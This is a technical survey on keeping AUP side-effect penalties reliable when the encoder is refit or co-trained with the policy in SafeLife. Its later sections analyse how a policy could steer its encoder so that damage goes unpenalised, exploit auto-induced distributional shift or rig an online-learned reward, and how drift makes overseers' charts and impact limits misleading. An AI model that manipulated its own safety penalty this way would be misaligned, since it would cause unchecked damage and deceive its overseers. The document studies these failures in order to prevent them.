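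But an alarm detects change, and *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that change doesn't always make retraining worthwhile. The states a policy visits keep changing as it learns, so an alarm might sound constantly early in training, even though the policy would soon leave many of those states behind. The alarm could also miss an encoder gap and stay silent when a refit was most needed.

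*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the cost of retraining against the losses from keeping an older model. For AUP, the cost is easy to state, but the losses are hard to measure because the agent never receives the correct penalty, whereas a fraud detector's operators eventually find out which transactions were fraudulent. SafeLife has a side-effect score, but designers have to reserve it for testing.

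One error that the agent can measure is the gap between the Q-network's estimate and what follows:

|w·E(s) + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)|

If the Q-network's prediction error rises on the policy's recent experience, the network probably needs more training there. The error at a single step is noisy on boards with random elements, so the designer would need to average over many steps. A low error doesn't rule out a gap in the encoder, because a Q-network can predict a useless feature perfectly.

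Refits take time, which weakens the case for an alarm. *When to Retrain* stresses that the old model stays in use after the decision to retrain, until its replacement is ready. Training a SafeLife Q-network takes about a quarter as many steps as the policy's usual training. If the policy keeps learning meanwhile, the new penalty is out of date when it arrives. Pausing the policy avoids this lag, but the refit still takes just as many steps.

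With so few refits possible, a schedule with widening gaps seems a reasonable default, and an alarm could trigger the next refit early. One of Skew-Fit's schedules increases the interval from 500 to 1,000 steps after the first 50,000 steps. The shrinking gains in iterated training of language models also support widening the gaps, though neither result is enough to determine how to space refits in AUP.

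### Replacing old goals or adding new ones

After a refit, the designer can discard the old auxiliary goal or keep it beside the new one. Discarding it is simple and keeps the number of Q-networks constant, but any damage that only the old goal registered then goes unpenalized.

Keeping the old goal preserves some of that protection, but the AUP average dilutes it. Suppose the old goal gives a penalty of 3.6 for breaking an object, and two new goals give a penalty of 0. The combined penalty is (3.6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1.2. In the earlier shortcut example, the agent went around the object as long as the penalty was above 1, so it would still do so here. Adding a third new goal with a penalty of 0 would reduce the combined penalty to 0.9, and the agent would break the object.

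Adding the penalties instead would keep the total at 3.6. However, an action that affected all the goals would then be penalized more with every refit, which could push the agent towards inaction. Taking the largest penalty would also keep the 3.6 without this growth, but it amplifies errors. With the independent errors assumed earlier, of standard deviation σ, the average false penalty on a harmless action rises from about 1.13σ to about 1.88σ when the designer takes the largest of three penalties. Averaging the three would leave it at about 1.13σ.

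The Q-networks for old goals also need retraining, because the policy keeps reaching states they have never seen. If the designer retrained every Q-network at each of three refits, at 1 million steps each, the initial training and the three refits would take 1, 2, 3 and 4 million steps. That is 10 million in total, compared with 4 million if new goals replaced the old ones. An off-policy learner could train all the Q-networks on the same stored experience, but it would need to keep each old encoder to compute the old rewards in new states.

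Agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did poorly in SafeLife, so those results give little reason to use several goals. The rewards all came from an encoder trained on random play, however, and goals whose encoders learned from different stages of training might still help. But a designer who starts with one goal and adds another at each of three refits will have four, as many as some of the agents that did poorly.

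## Training the encoder together with the policy

A co-trained encoder learns from the agent's latest observations throughout policy training. Its coverage keeps up with the states the agent visits, so nobody has to decide when to refit it, and the agent needs no preparatory stages. In SafeLife, skipping those stages could free up to 1.1 million of the 5 million training steps. However, the auxiliary goal keeps changing throughout training, partly because of the agent's own behaviour.

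No experiment appears to have compared frozen and co-trained encoders in an AUP penalty. The closest evidence comes from encoders that define other rewards, such as a reward for exploring, and from a SafeLife method that uses a second agent instead of an encoder.

### The proposal to learn everything at once

Turner and colleagues suggested off-policy learning, which would let an agent learn its auxiliary Q-values and its policy together. Turner repeated the suggestion in the thesis, again without testing it. The suggestion doesn't mention the encoder, so a designer could follow it with a frozen encoder and a fixed auxiliary goal.

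The SafeLife agent could not learn this way because it used PPO, which learns about the policy that is choosing the actions. PPO can therefore estimate how well an agent could pursue the auxiliary goal only by running an agent that pursues it. An off-policy learner can learn from steps recorded under any policy. It would use each step of the task policy twice, computing the penalized task reward to update the policy and w·E(s) to update the auxiliary Q-network, much as the gridworld agent did with its tables. The agent would no longer need to spend a million steps pursuing the auxiliary goal with no penalty for side effects.

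The penalty would be unreliable early on, when the Q-network had learned little, but λ would also be small. If λ rose evenly from 0.001 to 0.1 over 5 million steps, it would be about 0.02, a fifth of its final value, after the first million. By then the Q-network would have had its usual number of training steps. It might learn less than usual from those steps, though, because a task policy takes few destructive actions.

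Training the encoder together with the policy adds an update to each round. The agent trains the autoencoder on a sample of stored screens, recomputes the auxiliary rewards and then updates the Q-values. With this extra update, the Q-network no longer has a fixed target, and the earlier bounds for continuous drift apply.

An agent can learn to measure side effects during training while the quantity being measured stays fixed. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes an auxiliary reward based on how well the agent could carry out possible future tasks, which the designer has to define. The agent computes this reward as it learns about the environment. Training improves its estimates of how well it could do those tasks, whereas training an AUP encoder also changes the tasks.

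### Encoders that reward exploration

The study of curiosity by Burda and colleagues compared learned and fixed features directly, looking for ones that were compact, informative and stable. Their agent's reward was

r = ‖f(x,a) − E(x′)‖²

where E(x′) is the features of the next observation and f(x,a) is the agent's prediction of them. This reward changes during training for two reasons. The predictor improves, which is the purpose of the method, since a familiar place should stop being interesting. The features may also change, and the researchers wanted to minimize that.

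The researchers tried four kinds of features on eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros. Raw pixels did badly in every game. Features from a variational autoencoder, the design that SafeLife's encoder uses, did no better than the other two kinds. The researchers found the autoencoder features somewhat unstable and left them out of later experiments. The experiments already divided rewards by a running estimate of the spread of the discounted totals, so correcting for changes in scale was not enough to make the autoencoder competitive.

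That left features from a fixed random network and *inverse-dynamics features*, which come from an encoder that learns to infer which action led from one observation to the next. Such an encoder tends to keep information about what the agent controls and may ignore what the agent cannot immediately affect. The researchers compared the two on 48 Atari games, using the game score only for evaluation. Curiosity-driven agents beat a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. The inverse-dynamics features did better than the random ones in 55% of the games.

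That is about 26 games out of 48. If both kinds of features were equally likely to win each game, the learned features would win at least 26 about a third of the time, so the result is close to a tie. It suggests that a fixed, untrained encoder can do about as well as one that keeps changing as it learns, in the environment where the agent trains.

The learned features had a clearer advantage on a new Mario level. Burda and colleagues trained agents on Level 1-1, continued their training on another level, and compared them with agents trained from scratch on that level. Both kinds of features helped on Level 1-2, which has different enemies and terrain but the same daytime colours. On Level 1-3, which is set at night, only the inverse-dynamics features helped. The researchers reported these results only as learning curves, without summary scores, and said the finding needed testing in more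 environments. The comparison doesn't separate features that were already general from features that adapted during the further training. For AUP, only the second possibility would favour co-training the encoder over freezing a better one.

They also ignored the end-of-episode signal and let returns continue into the next episode. If AUP computed auxiliary Q-values this way, drift that added a constant to the auxiliary reward would no longer change the penalty for finishing a level, because no action would end the stream of rewards. But the penalty for irreversible damage would shrink. Finishing a damaged level would take the agent to a fresh one, so the damage would reduce the auxiliary Q-value only until the agent reached the exit.

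Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, found stronger evidence for a fixed encoder. Their method, RE3, rewards an agent for reaching observations unlike those it has stored:

r = log(‖y − yₖ‖ + 1)

Here y denotes the features of the current observation and yₖ those of its k-th nearest neighbour in memory, with k = 3. A fixed random network computes the features, so the distance between any two observations stays the same throughout training, and the agent can store features once and reuse them. With a co-trained encoder, the agent would have to re-encode its memory after each update.

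The researchers ran the same method with other encoders on simulated movement tasks, five times each. Agents learned faster with the random encoder than with either of two encoders that kept training, one on inverse dynamics and the other on telling observations apart. The researchers attributed this to the stability of fixed features. The random encoder also did better than a fixed one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so being fixed was not enough. No agent used an encoder that had trained on the task's own images and then stopped, so the experiment can't separate the effect of continued updates from the effect of what the encoders had learned.

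The same amount of drift would probably harm an AUP penalty more than it harms RE3's reward. RE3's reward depends only on distances between encoded states, which don't change when features reverse, swap places or rotate into one another. AUP's auxiliary reward, w·E(s), changes in all three cases. Co-training did worse than a fixed random encoder in RE3, even though RE3's reward doesn't respond to some of the changes that matter most in AUP.

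### An encoder that defines a robot's goals

A recent robotics method shows that co-training can work when the encoder defines a reward of nearly the same form as AUP's. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BeJEPA*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to reach a chosen posture, position and heading. Its reward for being in state s with target state g is

r = E(s)·E(g)

which is a weighted sum of latent features, like w·E(s). The method trains a short-term predictor, which estimates the features after one action, and a long-term predictor, which estimates the average discounted features of the states the policy will go on to visit. Both learn during policy training, and both send gradients to the encoder.

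To see what each predictor contributed, the researchers blocked its gradient to the encoder while leaving the rest of the method in place.

| Predictors that train the encoder | Mean position error | Mean heading error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 m | 24.0° |
| Short-term only | 0.89 m | 25.4° |
| Long-term only | 1.23 m | 34.1° |

Long-term predictions are unreliable while the policy is unskilled, which may explain why training on them alone worked poorly. Yan and colleagues gave the short-term predictor more influence early in training and reduced that influence later. An AUP designer who wants the auxiliary Q-network to help train the encoder might likewise wait until the network's estimates are reasonably good.

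BeJEPA has protections against drift that AUP lacks. Its weights are the encoder's own features for the target, so if a feature changes sign, its weight does too and their product stays the same. AUP's weights w are fixed numbers, so they do not follow the features. BeJEPA's protection holds as long as the agent re-encodes the target, but some of its training uses goals stored in their old encoding. The method also scales every feature vector to the same length, which prevents the reward from growing with the encoder's output. The robot experiments did not test a pretrained, frozen version of the encoder, so they don't show that co-training was better than freezing.

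### A co-trained safety agent in SafeLife

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* compares a frozen impact measure with one that keeps learning, and does so in SafeLife. Its measure is a second agent, the *safe agent*, which trains on SafeLife's step-by-step side-effect information. The task agent minimizes

(usual PPO loss) + β · (distance between the two agents' action probabilities)

so it pays a cost for choosing actions that the safe agent would be unlikely to choose. In one version, the safe agent started untrained and learned alongside the task agent. In the other, it came from an earlier run on a different task and stayed frozen.

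The researchers tested both versions on four tasks, using 100 levels that the agents had not trained on. The results were mostly similar. On append-dynamic, where the agent builds patterns on a board that changes by itself, the co-trained version finished levels faster and earned slightly more task reward, but it had no reported advantage on side effects.

Several differences could explain that result. The penalty strength, β, was 0.01 with the co-trained safe agent and 0.005 with the frozen one. The frozen safe agent used for append-dynamic was also trained on a different task, removing patterns from boards that don't change by themselves, so it may have had the wrong experience. A frozen safe agent trained on append-dynamic would have made the comparison fairer. The frozen agent did transfer well to most tasks, which is a point in favour of freezing.

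SARL also avoids the main risks of co-training. The safe agent's own reward stays fixed, so its training target doesn't move, and it trains in separate copies of the environment instead of on the task agent's data. The researchers also kept whichever policy had done best so far on the test levels, which would hide temporary failures caused by a fluctuating measure.

### How the policy can change its own penalty

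In AUP, an encoder trained with the policy normally learns from the task agent's data. The policy could then affect its own penalty through gradients, through the data it collects, or by deliberately choosing behaviour that changes the encoder. Each route needs different precautions, and its risk depends on the learning algorithm.

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) distinguishes between when an encoder is trained and which objectives train it. An encoder can learn during policy training and still be *decoupled*, meaning that gradients from the policy and value objectives do not update it. A decoupled AUP encoder would learn only from its autoencoder's loss.

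Ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO make actions more likely if they earned more penalized reward than expected, but do not calculate how a change to the encoder would alter the penalty. If the policy and the encoder share layers, the policy's updates will still change the features in ways that help it choose actions. These changes add drift but do not push the encoder towards lower penalties. Yarats and colleagues found that a similar flow of gradients from the actor hurt learning.

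Some agents improve their actions by backpropagating through learned networks. BeJEPA's policy learns this way, and Yan and colleagues freeze the encoder and predictors while they update the policy. Without that precaution, an AUP agent whose Q-network reads latent features could reduce |Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅)| by adjusting the features until the two Q-values matched, without changing its behaviour.

Training the auxiliary Q-network creates a similar shortcut if its gradients reach the encoder through the auxiliary reward. An encoder that gives every observation the same features makes the reward perfectly predictable. In a task that never ends, every action would then have the same auxiliary Q-value, and the penalty would be 0 everywhere. BeJEPA blocks gradients through its prediction targets and adds a term that discourages redundant features.

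Even with every gradient blocked, the policy determines which observations the encoder trains on, and this can undo a working penalty. Suppose a linear autoencoder has a single feature and trains on screens that vary independently in whether an object is broken and where the agent is standing. The feature will follow whichever causes more variance. If a share p of the screens show the object broken, and breaking it changes the screen by one unit, the variance from damage is p(1 − p). Let the variance from the agent's position be 0.05.

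When half the screens show damage, the variance of damage is 0.25, so the feature tracks damage. As the agent learns to be careful, the fraction of screens showing damage, p, falls. Below about 5%, the feature switches to tracking position. Once the Q-values adjust to this change, the penalty for breaking the object disappears. The agent may then break it more often until the feature tracks damage again, and the cycle can repeat. The feature would also stop tracking damage if the agent broke the object more than about 95% of the time, because damage would then be so common that it varied little between screens.

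The agent in this example isn't trying to change its encoder. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a more general form of the question of whether it would learn to do so. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learner's data that its own behaviour causes. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if doing so would improve the learner's performance. It is *hidden* if the learner would not discover the behaviour even with unlimited training.

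One of their tests was a game that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives 1/2 more reward on the current turn, whatever the previous move was, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so an agent should ignore the next reward and defect. Learning to cooperate would show that the agent had found a way to increase its reward by changing its own future situation.

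A simple policy-gradient learner almost always defected, as intended. This changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate got better rewards later, so selection kept them. Larger populations and more frequent selection made this more likely.

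Q-learning could also fail without any selection. In three of five runs, the agent continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its actions usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, so its estimates don't separate the effect of the current action from that of the previous one.

Both failures have counterparts in AUP. If a designer trains several agents with co-trained encoders and keeps the one with the highest penalized reward, the choice favours agents whose encoders have stopped registering damage. Scoring every agent with the same frozen penalty would remove that advantage. The Q-learning result matters because the proposal for simultaneous training relies on off-policy learning, and Q-learning is the standard off-policy method. An agent that has been breaking things may have an encoder that lowers the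 penalty for breaking things. The learner would then associate the action with a low penalty that its earlier behaviour caused.

The encoder's update rate affects how strongly training can reinforce actions that lower later penalties. With γ = 0.97, a penalty 20 steps later counts for 54% of its value, and one 250 steps later for only 0.05%. If the encoder updates on every step, an action could in principle earn credit for lowering penalties soon afterwards. If it updates every few thousand steps, discounting removes nearly all of that credit, although a designer choosing between runs can still select for the lower penalties.

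Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of an environment so that a learner that changes one copy seldom receives the benefit. An AUP designer could do the same by rotating several policies among several encoders. In the game, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of learners without selection, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Swapping didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had increased the drift in users' interests. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only once the recommender's accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that a weak agent's passing such a test is poor evidence about a stronger agent.

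**Deliberate steering.** An agent that can predict how its experience will change its reward may choose experiences to steer that change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward while pursuing it. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if what it learns depends only on facts about the environment. A weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*, meaning that the agent's choice of actions doesn't change the learned reward on average.

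In one of their experiments, a robot on a small grid can collect money or a stethoscope, and either of two parents can tell it which career is correct. The money is worth 10 if the correct career is banking, the stethoscope is worth 1 if it is medicine, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Both parents would say medicine. A robot that has not asked considers both careers equally likely, so it avoids the parents and takes the money, expecting a reward of 4.9. Under the correct reward it gets −0.1, although 0.9 was possible.

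The robot used ordinary Q-learning and could discover this strategy because its state included both its position and its current belief about the reward. SafeLife's policy does not observe its encoder's parameters, which makes the same discovery much harder. An agent that planned ahead using a model of its own training would not have that limitation.

Making the encoder's training unriggable would not be enough to protect AUP. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player whose side depends on a coin toss and who can swap the rewards for winning and losing beforehand. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the player will swap them because losing on purpose is easier. The sign of an autoencoder's feature is similarly arbitrary. In the earlier room example, reversing the feature cut the penalty for breaking the object from 3.6 to 0.36. If an agent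 could choose to reverse the sign, the average over possible signs might not change, but the agent would get a weaker penalty every time.

They also describe making any such process uninfluenceable by learning the reward that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Staged training does something close to this. Its default policy is random play, which happens before the task policy exists, so the task policy cannot affect the encoder. A designer could keep training the encoder without losing this property by collecting new screens only from a separate agent with a fixed policy. But the encoder would then be trained on the screens that agent reaches instead of those the task agent reaches, which are the ones it needs to cover. Training it on screens that depend on the task policy would always leave it open to some influence from that policy.

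### Partial remedies

The available precautions therefore reduce the policy's influence without removing it, unless they also give up the coverage that makes co-training attractive.

| Precaution | Influence through gradients | Influence through data, including deliberate steering |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders for policy and penalty | Removed | Remains |
| Shared encoder with the policy's gradients blocked | Removed | Remains |
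| Slowly averaged copy of the encoder | Delayed | Delayed |
| Frozen early layers | Limited to the later layers | Limited to the later layers |
| Separate encoder trained only on a fixed policy's data | Removed | Removed |

Separate encoders are the simplest choice. RE3 uses one network to measure novelty and another to supply the policy's input, so the policy can improve its own features without changing the reward. A shared encoder uses less memory, and blocking the policy's gradients from reaching it also keeps them from changing the penalty, but the policy then has to work with features that suit the autoencoder. Gradients must be blocked from every objective that depends on the policy's reward, including the value network's loss.

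Reinforcement learning systems often keep a slowly averaged copy of a network. After each update, the copy's parameters move a small fraction τ of the way towards those of the network being trained. BeJEPA uses such a copy of its long-term predictor to produce learning targets. An AUP designer could instead keep an averaged copy of the encoder and use it to define the auxiliary reward, though there appears to be no published test of this.

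Averaging would work well against noise but much less well against steady drift. If each update scatters a parameter independently around a fixed value, the copy's standard deviation is √(τ/(2 − τ)) times the parameter's, or about 5% of it for τ = 0.005. If the parameter keeps moving in one direction at a constant speed, the copy eventually moves at the same speed, about 1/τ updates behind, and the auxiliary reward then changes as fast as it would have without averaging.

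Averaging can also make the penalty temporarily insensitive to damage during a reversal. Suppose the encoder in the room example reverses by changing the sign of a linear output layer, and the copy follows with τ = 0.005. After about 138 updates, the copy is halfway between the two versions, and its feature is 0 for both the intact and the broken object. The auxiliary reward then no longer distinguishes them.

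The delay's one benefit is that the policy would get little credit for changing its encoder. If the encoder updates on every step, a lag of 200 steps reduces the weight of any effect on later penalties to about 0.2% at γ = 0.97. The policy's data would still change the encoder eventually.

Some agents that use an encoder's output as input freeze only its early layers, as a compromise. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder*, pretrained an image network on photographs, froze its first three layers and trained the last one with the agent's world model. Their method, APE, averaged 828 points over 16 simulated control tasks, compared with 803 for the same kind of agent without the pretrained encoder. Its advantage was larger early in training. On three of the tasks, it averaged 837 after 100,000 steps, compared with 459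 for the other agent.

Training an encoder on photographs avoids the bias of random play, because the data don't depend on where the agent starts. RE3's poor result with an ImageNet encoder suggests that photographs may be a bad basis for a reward, but that encoder had no trainable layer to help it adapt. APE doesn't use its features to define a reward, and it reports no results for a fully frozen version of its own pretrained encoder, so its results don't show how much the trainable layer contributed.

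In AUP, freezing the encoder's early layers would preserve general visual features but would not keep the auxiliary goal fixed, because the last layer determines how those features combine, and changes to that layer alone can reverse or mix the outputs. Freezing some of the outputs would limit changes to the goal more reliably. If no feature moves by more than δ in an update, freezing k of the Z features lowers the earlier limit on the change in the auxiliary reward from Zδ to (Z − k)δ. The frozen features would keep part of the goal constant while the others adapted to new states, but the agent would still have to relearn the Q-values of the combined reward whenever the other features changed.

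## Keeping penalties from different times comparable

An AUP penalty of 2 represents the same impact early and late in training only if the auxiliary goal has stayed the same. The SafeLife researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each trial, so auxiliary reward was not comparable across trials, and they judged learning by the slope of each reward curve instead of its height. Updating the encoder during a trial creates the same problem within that trial.

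### Where training and oversight compare penalties

Raising the penalty weight λ over time works as intended only if the penalty itself keeps its scale. If a designer raises λ from 0.05 to 0.1 while drift halves the encoder's output, the weighted penalty for a given action stays the same instead of doubling. Lowering λ over time has a similar weakness. In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues suggested reducing λ until the agent behaves effectively, to avoid deploying an agent that is too incautious. With a drifting encoder, the agent may start to act because drift has shrunk the unweighted penalty rather than because λ is lower.

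A fixed impact limit can fail even if λ stays the same. Suppose an overseer blocks every action with a penalty above 1. In the earlier room example, reversing the encoder's feature cut the correct penalty for breaking the object from 3.6 to 0.36. The limit would therefore block the action before the reversal but allow it afterwards. If the encoder's output had grown tenfold instead, the limit would block a harmless step whose penalty used to be 0.2.

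Off-policy learners store old steps with their rewards, including the penalties. If half the stored breakages have a penalty of 3.6 and half have 0.36, the learner fits their average, 1.98, which is wrong for both goals.

A chart of the average penalty can mislead the agent's overseers. An agent that breaks an object on 1% of its steps, and otherwise has no penalty, averages 0.036 before the reversal and 0.0036 after it. Impact appears to fall by 90% on the chart, but the agent does as much damage as before. Scoring every version of the policy with one stored penalty would avoid this, though the chart would then show only the damage that penalty registers.

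### Measuring drift with anchor states

To measure drift directly, a designer can store a set of observations, called *anchor states*, along with the features a reference version of the encoder gave them. After each update, the designer encodes the same observations again. Any difference in the features must come from the encoder, because the observations haven't changed.

A careful agent's recent observations contain little damage, so the anchors should include pairs of screens that show the same board before and after something breaks. The designer should also keep the anchors out of the encoder's training data. Otherwise, training could keep the features stable on the anchors while they drift on other observations.

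Comparing the old and new features gives the earliest warning, but features can change a lot without affecting the auxiliary reward if w gives them little weight, so the auxiliary rewards are worth comparing too. If E′ is the updated encoder, the largest value of |w·E′(s) − w·E(s)| on any anchor is a lower bound on ε, the largest change in the auxiliary reward across all states.

The designer can also rank the actions at each anchor by penalty and check whether the order has changed. A ranking ignores changes of scale, which λ can offset, but it can miss serious drift. In the room, breaking the object has a higher penalty than waiting both before and after the reversal, so the ranking stays the same even though the penalty for breaking it falls by 90%. The designer therefore needs to check the sizes of the penalties too. If the Q-network reads raw observations, the designer also has to repeat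 the check after the Q-values have been relearned, because the penalties don't change until then.

Reconstruction error, the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, can't replace these checks. Suppose the new encoder outputs AE(s), where A is any invertible matrix, and the new decoder begins by multiplying its input by A⁻¹. The decoder then recovers the original code E(s) and rebuilds the same image, so the error doesn't change however much A mixes, reverses or rescales the features. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez et al., 2025) describes a similar ambiguity in *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent items such as films or documents. The training objective usually depends only on distances or dot products between these lists, and rotating or reflecting the whole space changes neither.

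Reconstruction error can fall even as the goal gets worse. The one-feature encoder in the co-training example switches from tracking damage to tracking position because that helps it reconstruct the screens.

### Realigning the auxiliary goal

When E′ = AE, the designer can restore the old goal by changing the weights. The new weights w′ have to satisfy w′·AE(s) = w·E(s) in every state. Moving A to the other side of the dot product gives Aᵀw′ = w, so

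w′ = A⁻ᵀw

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. In the room, A is −1, so the weight changes sign. The intact object earns 0.2 again, the broken one earns −0.2, and the correct penalty for breaking it returns from 0.36 to 3.6. If the designer makes this correction before the Q-values start to relearn, a Q-network that reads raw observations has nothing to relearn. One that reads latent features also needs A⁻¹E′(s) as its input.

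With two features, the correction can undo mixing. Suppose the old features were an object's condition c and the agent's position p, with weights 0.8 and 0.3, and an update changes the features to p and −2c. The old weights would then give a reward of 0.8p − 0.6c, which favours damaging the object. New weights of 0.3 and −0.4 restore the original reward, 0.3p + 0.8c.

In practice the designer has to estimate A:

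1. Store the anchors' features and auxiliary rewards before the update.
2. Update the encoder and encode the anchors again.
3. On most of the anchors, find the matrix A and constant offset b that best predict the new features from the old ones.
4. Compute w′, and subtract w′·b from the new reward if episodes can end.
5. On the remaining anchors, compare the corrected reward with the stored one.

With a single auxiliary goal, the designer can skip A and predict the stored auxiliary reward directly from the new features, using only one weight per feature and an offset. This avoids inverting A, which magnifies errors when the update has nearly erased a feature.

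The error left in the last step is the *residual*. If it is at most ρ in every state, the earlier bound limits the resulting error in the penalty to 2ρ/(1−γ). A large residual means that no weighted sum of the new features can recover the old goal. If the encoder has stopped representing whether the object is broken, for example, no choice of weights will restore that information. The designer then has to keep the old encoder for the old goal or accept a new goal and relearn its Q-values.

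| Change in the encoder | Reconstruction error | Residual after realignment | Can new weights restore the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature reversed | Unchanged | 0 | Yes |
| Output doubled | Unchanged | 0 | Yes |
| Features mixed by an invertible matrix | Unchanged | 0 | Yes |
| Feature tracks position instead of damage | May fall | Large | No |

SafeLife's encoder had one feature, so A would be a single number. Realignment could correct only a reversal, a rescaling or an offset.

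A residual of 0 in every possible state would mean that the realigned goal was identical to the old one, so further training had not improved it. Realignment is useful when the old and new goals agree on the anchors but differ in states that the old encoder represented badly. The residual can't show whether the new goal is better in those states.

### Alignment in language and search

Researchers who study how word meanings change train a separate embedding on the texts of each period. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016) explains that each embedding can come out with an arbitrary rotation, which preserves similarities within a period but prevents comparison of the same word across periods. The paper corrects this with *orthogonal Procrustes* alignment, which finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings the old vectors closest to the new ones. If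 the columns of X and Y are the old and new vectors, the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ is UΣVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ rotate or reflect and Σ stretches. Leaving out Σ gives Q = UVᵀ.

Q cannot change scale, so if the encoder's output doubled, the AUP penalty would still be twice as large after Q was applied. An unrestricted matrix also corrects scale, but it can fit noise when there are few anchors. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) proposes a relaxed constraint that keeps the overall geometry while allowing slight local adjustments.

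*Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) assumes that most words keep their meaning, so a word that fails to align may have changed. AUP could use the residuals of individual anchors in the same way. If screens of intact objects align well and screens of broken ones do not, the encoder has probably changed how it represents damage. Averaging the residuals over all the anchors could hide this change if few of them show damage.

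*Dynamics of Meaning* (2026) aligns Sinhala texts from different centuries using 210 anchor words. It measures both the residual and the size of the rotation, ‖Q − I‖, where I is the identity matrix. For the reversed feature in the room, the residual is 0 and the size of the rotation is 2, the largest possible with one feature. Together, these values indicate a large change that the designer can correct.

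Search engines need alignment when they replace the model that encodes their documents. *Cost Scales with Change, Not Corpus Size* (2026) describes encoding only a small anchor set with both models and using Procrustes alignment for the remaining documents. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) measured how well this works when a newer model encodes the queries but a million stored texts keep their old encodings. Without alignment, searches achieved 59–72% of the recall they would have had if every text were re-encoded. A rotation estimated from 20,000 texts raised this to 95–97%.

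When the old model was a much simpler kind of model, recall was 21% without alignment and 59% with a rotation and rescaling. Aligning with a small neural network raised recall to 72%, so a nonlinear map can recover some of what a linear one loses. Vejendla suggests using poor recovery to measure how severe the drift is. Rare items aligned less accurately than common ones, and in AUP these would include damaged states.

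Maystre and colleagues proved that if the dot products between pairs of vectors change by δ on average (root-mean-square), aligning the vectors with the best rotation leaves an average squared distance of at most √(2D)·δ, where D is the number of features. With four features and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.028. The guarantee applies only to the average over all vectors, so a few damaged states could still be poorly aligned.

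They also tested classifiers trained to predict film genres from an old embedding, much as a Q-network might learn from old latent features. On later versions of the embedding, a rotation worked better than an unrestricted linear map, but three methods that changed how the new embedding was trained worked better than either.

*Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (Hu, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes one of those methods, which trains each new product-recommendation model together with a linear map back to the previous version. Models built on the first version lost 22–31% of their performance when they received later features directly, 6–10% with a map estimated afterwards, and less than 1% with joint training. Joint training made the recommendations about 3% worse. An AUP designer could likewise add a term to the autoencoder's loss that penalizes losing information relevant to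 the old goal, though this would somewhat limit what the autoencoder can learn about new states.

Hu and colleagues also showed that errors can grow when maps form a chain, because the newest error passes through every earlier map. After 20 updates, that error passes through 19 maps, and it would grow about sixfold if each map stretched it by 10%. An AUP designer can avoid the chain by storing the anchors' original features and aligning every version directly with the first.

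Another approach prevents drift. In *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026) assign each class of images a fixed point in the feature space and reserve points for future classes. Under their assumptions, features from updated models stay comparable on average with those from older models. AUP's autoencoder has no classes to assign points to, and adding a "damaged" class would require the designer to specify side effects in advance.

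### Normalizing the penalty

Dividing the penalty by its typical size seems simpler. The gridworld version divides by the sum of the auxiliary Q-values for doing nothing, and Turner and colleagues also suggested dividing by the penalty for some mild action. If the encoder's output doubles, the penalty and the divisor both double, so the scaled penalty stays the same.

This scaling doesn't correct a reversal. In the room, the scaled penalty for breaking the object is 3.6/2 = 1.8 before the reversal and 0.36/1.24 ≈ 0.29 once the Q-values have been relearned.

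The gridworld formula also requires positive auxiliary rewards, but latent features can be negative. Seven sweeps after the reversal, the Q-value of waiting is about −0.09 and the unscaled penalty is 0.23. Dividing the penalty by the Q-value gives about −2.6. AUP subtracts the scaled penalty from the reward, so the agent would earn a bonus for breaking the object.

Scaling even makes the penalty sensitive to some drift that would otherwise leave it unchanged. Adding 0.4 to the auxiliary reward everywhere in the original room leaves the unscaled penalty at 3.6 but raises the Q-value of waiting from 2 to 6, so the scaled penalty falls from 1.8 to 0.6.

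Designers can instead divide the penalty by its running standard deviation or root-mean-square. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained simulated fruit flies with 20 kinds of exploration reward and divided several of them by a running root-mean-square. For a penalty, however, this divisor depends on how much damage the agent has been doing.

Suppose breaking an object has a penalty of 3.6 and every other action has a penalty of 0. If the agent breaks something on 1% of its steps, the root-mean-square is 0.36 and the normalized penalty for a breakage is 10. If it starts breaking things on 4% of its steps, the root-mean-square doubles and the normalized penalty falls to 5. Breaking things more often therefore reduces the penalty for each breakage. On a chart, the average normalized penalty would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2, although breakages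 had quadrupled. If breakages became twice as severe but no more frequent, the average would not change.

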